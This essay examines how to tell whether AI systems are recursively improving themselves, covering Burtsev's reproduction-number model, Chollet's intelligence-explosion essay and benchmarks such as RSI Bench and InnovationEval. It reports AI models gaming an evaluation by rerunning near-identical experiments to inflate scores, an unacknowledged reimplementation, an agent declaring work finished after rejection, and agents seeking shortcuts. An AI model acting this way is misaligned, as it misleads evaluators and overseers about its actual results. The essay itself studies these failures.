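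That test looks cheap compared with running a loop. Asawa and colleagues report that a full run of their benchmark costs between about $8 and $63. Testing eight saved versions from a loop five times each would therefore cost at most about $2,500, plus the cost of the runs without memory. A greater difficulty is that many self-improving agents are built for narrow work. AIDE², for instance, can only edit code to raise a numerical score, so someone would have to adapt it before it could answer questions about a database or play poker.

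## Whether a loop should be judged by its output instead

A company that just wants a better research agent may be happy with the one AIDE² produced, even though nobody has measured whether that agent learns unfamiliar tasks faster.

This suggests a rival standard, under which a loop improves itself if it builds better AI systems, by whatever means. The statistician I. J. Good reasoned along these lines in 1965, in a passage that Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reproduces. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Philosophers including David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom have since defended similar views at length, as Thorstad notes. The argument depends on whether each machine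 can build a better one, not on how many examples a machine needs to learn a new skill.

Judging a loop by its output still requires held-out tasks. It also requires a swap test if the claim is that the new system is also better at building its successor.

### Progress without faster learning

The main argument for the output standard is that progress can speed up even if no system ever needs fewer examples. Human history is a precedent. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) separates intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader problem-solving ability that includes the use of technology. Human intelligence has not changed much, but an engineer with a computer can solve problems that nobody could have solved in 1700. Tools and written knowledge made this possible, and they also made it easier to produce more of both.

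An AI loop could advance in the same way. Suppose an agent only speeds up the code that trains and runs it, and its first doubling of speed takes eight months. If each later doubling takes the same amount of work, the faster agent finishes the second in four months and the third in two. The agent still needs as many examples as before to learn a new task. Its score under Chollet's formula wouldn't change, because the formula leaves out time and computation.

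Know-how can have a similar effect. A loop that records which training recipes failed can use its next budget on more promising ones, and better engineering means fewer experiments crash.

But improvements usually get harder to find. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes eight months. If each takes three times as much work, the second doubling takes 12 months and the third takes 18.

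### What has to rise for progress to feed on itself

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns this race between ability and difficulty into a general model. It measures capability, x, by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale, so every halving of cost adds the same amount. The calculation holds the prices of resources constant, which means that more efficient code raises x but a sale on chips does not. The model is:

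rate of progress = r × f(x) × e^Φ

Here r is the baseline rate of research, which depends on resources such as staff and computers. The function f(x) describes how productive direct research is at the current level of capability, and it falls as the easy ideas run out. The last term is the boost from AI's own help, which arrives after a delay because developers have to build the next system first.

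Whether progress feeds on itself depends on a ratio that Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number:

R = χ × a / σ

- a is how much a small gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research.
- χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and makes it into the next system.
- σ (sigma) is how much harder the same gain makes further progress.

Suppose an improvement could make research 6% more productive, but only half of that benefit reaches the next system. If it also makes the next improvement 2% harder to find, R is 3/2, or 1.5. If it makes the next improvement 4% harder to find, R is 3/4, or 0.75. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. For the agent that speeds up its own code, R is 1 if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and about 0.63 if each takes three times as much.

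This supports the output standard, since a gain counts in the model whether it comes from faster learning or from tidier code. But it shows that fast progress is poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A bigger research budget raises r, which speeds up progress without changing R. So the 13-fold annual fall that Epoch AI estimated in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is compatible with R above or below 1.

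A loop has two further limits. A gain can grow by at most a factor of R per development cycle, however large the budget. If R is 2 and a new system is developed every year, the gain can at most double each year. R also falls as a field approaches the limits of its current methods. In Burtsev's illustrative scenario, σ starts at 2 and rises to 4 halfway to the limit. If χ × a stayed at 3, R would start at 1.5, fall to 1 a third of the way to the limit, and reach 0.75 halfway. A major scientific advance could move the limit and start the process again.

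The model also implies that testing loops one at a time can miss amplification that occurs only when they interact. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's. Neither would amplify its gains alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask under what conditions capability would become infinite in a finite time. They assume that capability grows at a rate proportional to its own value raised to a power p, and show that this happens only if p is above 1. If capability starts at 1 and grows each year at 0.1 times its square, it becomes infinite after ten years. If it grows at 0.1 times its value, it reaches only about 2.7 in that time. No physical system could follow the first curve for long, and the paper derives ceilings from limits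 such as power and memory. The answer also depends on how one measures capability, which Jafari and colleagues list as a limitation. For example, a quantity that grows exponentially has a p of 1, but its logarithm grows at a constant rate and so has a p of 0.

Nobody yet has good estimates to put into either model. Burtsev notes that current evaluations don't identify how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later AI development, which the parameter *a* represents.

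### Chollet's essay against an intelligence explosion

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, two years before proposing the definition, that an intelligence explosion was impossible. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he describes the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and places most human intelligence in civilization. He says the environment is currently the bottleneck, so a better brain would not achieve much by itself. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expected intelligence to keep growing along with civilization and AI, but at a linear pace, as in science.

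The first half of this argument supports judging a loop by its output. If most problem-solving ability lies in tools and shared knowledge, a loop that improves those is improving the right thing. The second half amounts to a claim that research gets harder about as fast as better tools make it easier. This may well have been true of science done by people, but whether it is true of AI research is an empirical question about R that the essay's general considerations cannot settle.

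The essay drew several replies, including MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which addresses it point by point. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to the essay's use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats brute-force search on random instances of an optimization problem. He pointed out that real problems are not random. A forum post, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, argues similarly that a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform people in this universe. Aaronson also disputed the essay's claim that extremely intelligent people don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, citing Newton, Einstein and von Neumann as counterexamples.

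According to Aaronson, Chollet also argued that recursive self-improvement is impossible because humans don't do it. The analogy is weak because people cannot copy their brains, change the copies and keep the best one, while a loop can do all of this with a model.

### Where accumulated skill could run out

The case for learning efficiency is that an AI system working on its successor has to solve problems nobody has solved, and each success uses up one that was within reach. If its ability depends on how well its training data covers a field, as Chollet and colleagues believe of reasoning models, it may make the improvements that resemble known ones and then stall. In Burtsev's terms, σ would rise sharply. A system that could learn a lot from a few experiments in an unfamiliar area would have a better chance of continuing to improve.

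This matters more when experiments are expensive. If a test takes a second and costs almost nothing, a loop can fail a million times at little expense. If each test is a training run that costs $1 million, needing 100 runs to judge an idea instead of 10 raises the cost from $10 million to $100 million.

Agents have had trouble with this kind of learning. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested them on unpublished research questions and found that they lacked creativity and judgment. R&D World adds that they were bad at backing out of dead ends. Two runs ended after spending $1,130 and $1,235 of a $3,000 budget. One of these agents declared the project finished seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake and spent its $3,000 in little more than two days, with about 100 hours left.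 These failures may be partly due to the harness, as two thirds of the coauthors surveyed beforehand had thought possible.

### Two counterexamples

Progress can accelerate without more efficient learning. The agent that only speeds up its own code never needs fewer examples to learn, but its progress accelerates for as long as R stays above 1. A defender of Chollet's criterion can fairly reply that this won't last, because code cannot run faster than the hardware allows. But a temporary acceleration could still produce very large gains, especially if the loop also improves its data and accumulates know-how.

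Faster learning is not sufficient either. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn most ARC-AGI-3 levels, but while playing, it had no way to change the model that OpenAI would train next. In Burtsev's model, χ was therefore zero, and so was R. Both would still have been zero if Astra had learned each game in a single move. To improve its successor, a system would need access to the training code, computers for its experiments, a reliable way to judge the results, and a process that puts the successful changes into the successor. People can run parts of that process, since χ measures how much of the benefit reaches the successor, not how independent the AI is.

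Faster learning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loop to accelerate. It is one of several ways to raise R, and it probably matters most when experiments are expensive and few existing methods are left to try. But testing whether the system has become more intelligent in Chollet's sense still requires measuring how efficiently it learns, and the code-optimizing agent fails that test no matter how fast it gets.

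### Tests of research output

The most direct way to apply the output standard is to ask AI agents to improve parts of AI systems. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe a benchmark from the company Scale AI with 45 such tasks, which about 60 researchers contributed. They range from choosing training data to making models run more efficiently. In each task:

1. The agent gets working code, data and a script for checking its progress, with a budget of at most 12 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI.
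2. It changes the code and runs experiments, using the script as often as it likes.
3. It submits its method with instructions for reproducing it.
4. The benchmark scores the submission on a hidden test.

As in SelfImprove-Bench, the score is the share of the gap that the agent closes between its starting point and a reference result. Here the reference is the best theoretically possible result, and agents that make things worse get negative scores.

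GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 13 models, closing an average of 29.7% of the gap over three attempts per task. Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. The agents made real progress on infrastructure and on post-training, which refines a model after its main training, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the main training. The agents' common mistakes included stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and looking for shortcuts.

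This pattern fits the output argument in one respect, because a loop that improves infrastructure can make computation more efficient without learning faster. The weak results on pre-training could mean that agents cope badly with less familiar problems, as the learning-efficiency argument predicts. They could also mean that 12 processor-hours are too few to learn much about pre-training, or that the remaining gap is mostly impossible to close. Yi and Gosai acknowledge that the theoretical best is not always achievable, and they report no human scores for comparison.

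RSI Bench concludes that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The low scores show that agents can't yet do this research well by themselves, but Burtsev's threshold does not correspond to any particular level of skill. A laboratory whose agents close 30% of such gaps could already have an R above 1 if people quickly build the gains into the next model and further gains stay easy to find. RSI Bench cannot detect this because, like AI4AI-Bench, it stops after one round, so the agent never does research with the system it has improved.

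Epoch AI's InnovationEval sets a single, much larger task, with 250 times the computing budget. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 processor-hours to invent a better post-training technique. Epoch compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

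On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it slowed training considerably, and Epoch's adjustment for time reduced the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique produced no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. An evaluator who relied on their write-ups would have counted both methods as successes.

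Newer models that had probably read the SDPO paper during training also fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial reimplementation that it did not acknowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the paper's results when Epoch gave it the text. These models had trouble even when they had the idea, so a lack of new ideas cannot be the whole problem. Carrying out a long project takes its own skills, which an agent could improve through practice without becoming a faster learner in general.

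InnovationEval is limited because it covers only one technique and a few models. It also compares the agents with a human project that had already succeeded. Many human teams with the same budget would presumably have found nothing as good.

Neither evaluation shows how much AI is speeding up research in practice. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, points out that measuring this from the pace of progress requires estimating how much of that progress is due to AI. It also warns that published reports of AI contributions are skewed towards successes. Repeated trials help with this bias. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts, several per model and some lasting eight days, at a contest to train a small language model faster.

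### The Riemann hypothesis

AI's mathematical output in autumn 2026 was impressive. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof filled 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

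No model could have recalled this proof, so it is strong evidence that a system with a lot of accumulated skill doesn't have to stall as soon as it meets unfamiliar problems. But it is weak evidence of how efficiently the system learned. In Chollet's ratio, the generalization difficulty was probably high, but the prior knowledge was enormous and the experience is unknown. The finished proof could be the same whether the system found it after a thousand failed attempts or a billion. Human guidance also matters, since VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies in such work.

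Mathematics also makes it unusually easy to substitute search for efficient learning. Lean gives exact feedback on every step, and a model can't get a false proof accepted by luck, however many times it tries. In InnovationEval, experiments were slow, their results were noisy, and the models did badly. The difference in feedback may not explain the difference in performance, but it is a good reason not to assume that success in mathematics will carry over to AI research.

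Earlier in the year, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics but scored low on ARC-AGI-3, a contrast that puzzled OpenAI. The harness's poor memory explained only part of the low score.

ARC Prize sees more of a connection. Faisal reports its view that leading AI systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. It thinks the Riemann proof drew on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, namely setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. But Sol's results suggest that a model can be strong in one area and weak in the other. On the output standard, even an important proof would count as self-improvement only if it, or the work of finding it, helped to build a better AI system.

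### ARC-AGI-4 and the problem of testing invention

In September, after Astra's results on the games, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones. Case and Danger describe it as a test of open-ended innovation.

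Such a test could bring the two standards closer together. An invention is an output, and the benchmark could also record how many experiments a system needed to produce it. A system that found a useful method after 20 experiments would then rank above one that found the same method after 2,000.

Prior knowledge is harder to control here than in the grid puzzles. A designer can keep a puzzle secret, but cannot easily tell whether a model's training data included the idea that solves it. InnovationEval therefore used a paper that its first two models had not seen, but newer models had apparently memorized it by the time Epoch AI published the results.
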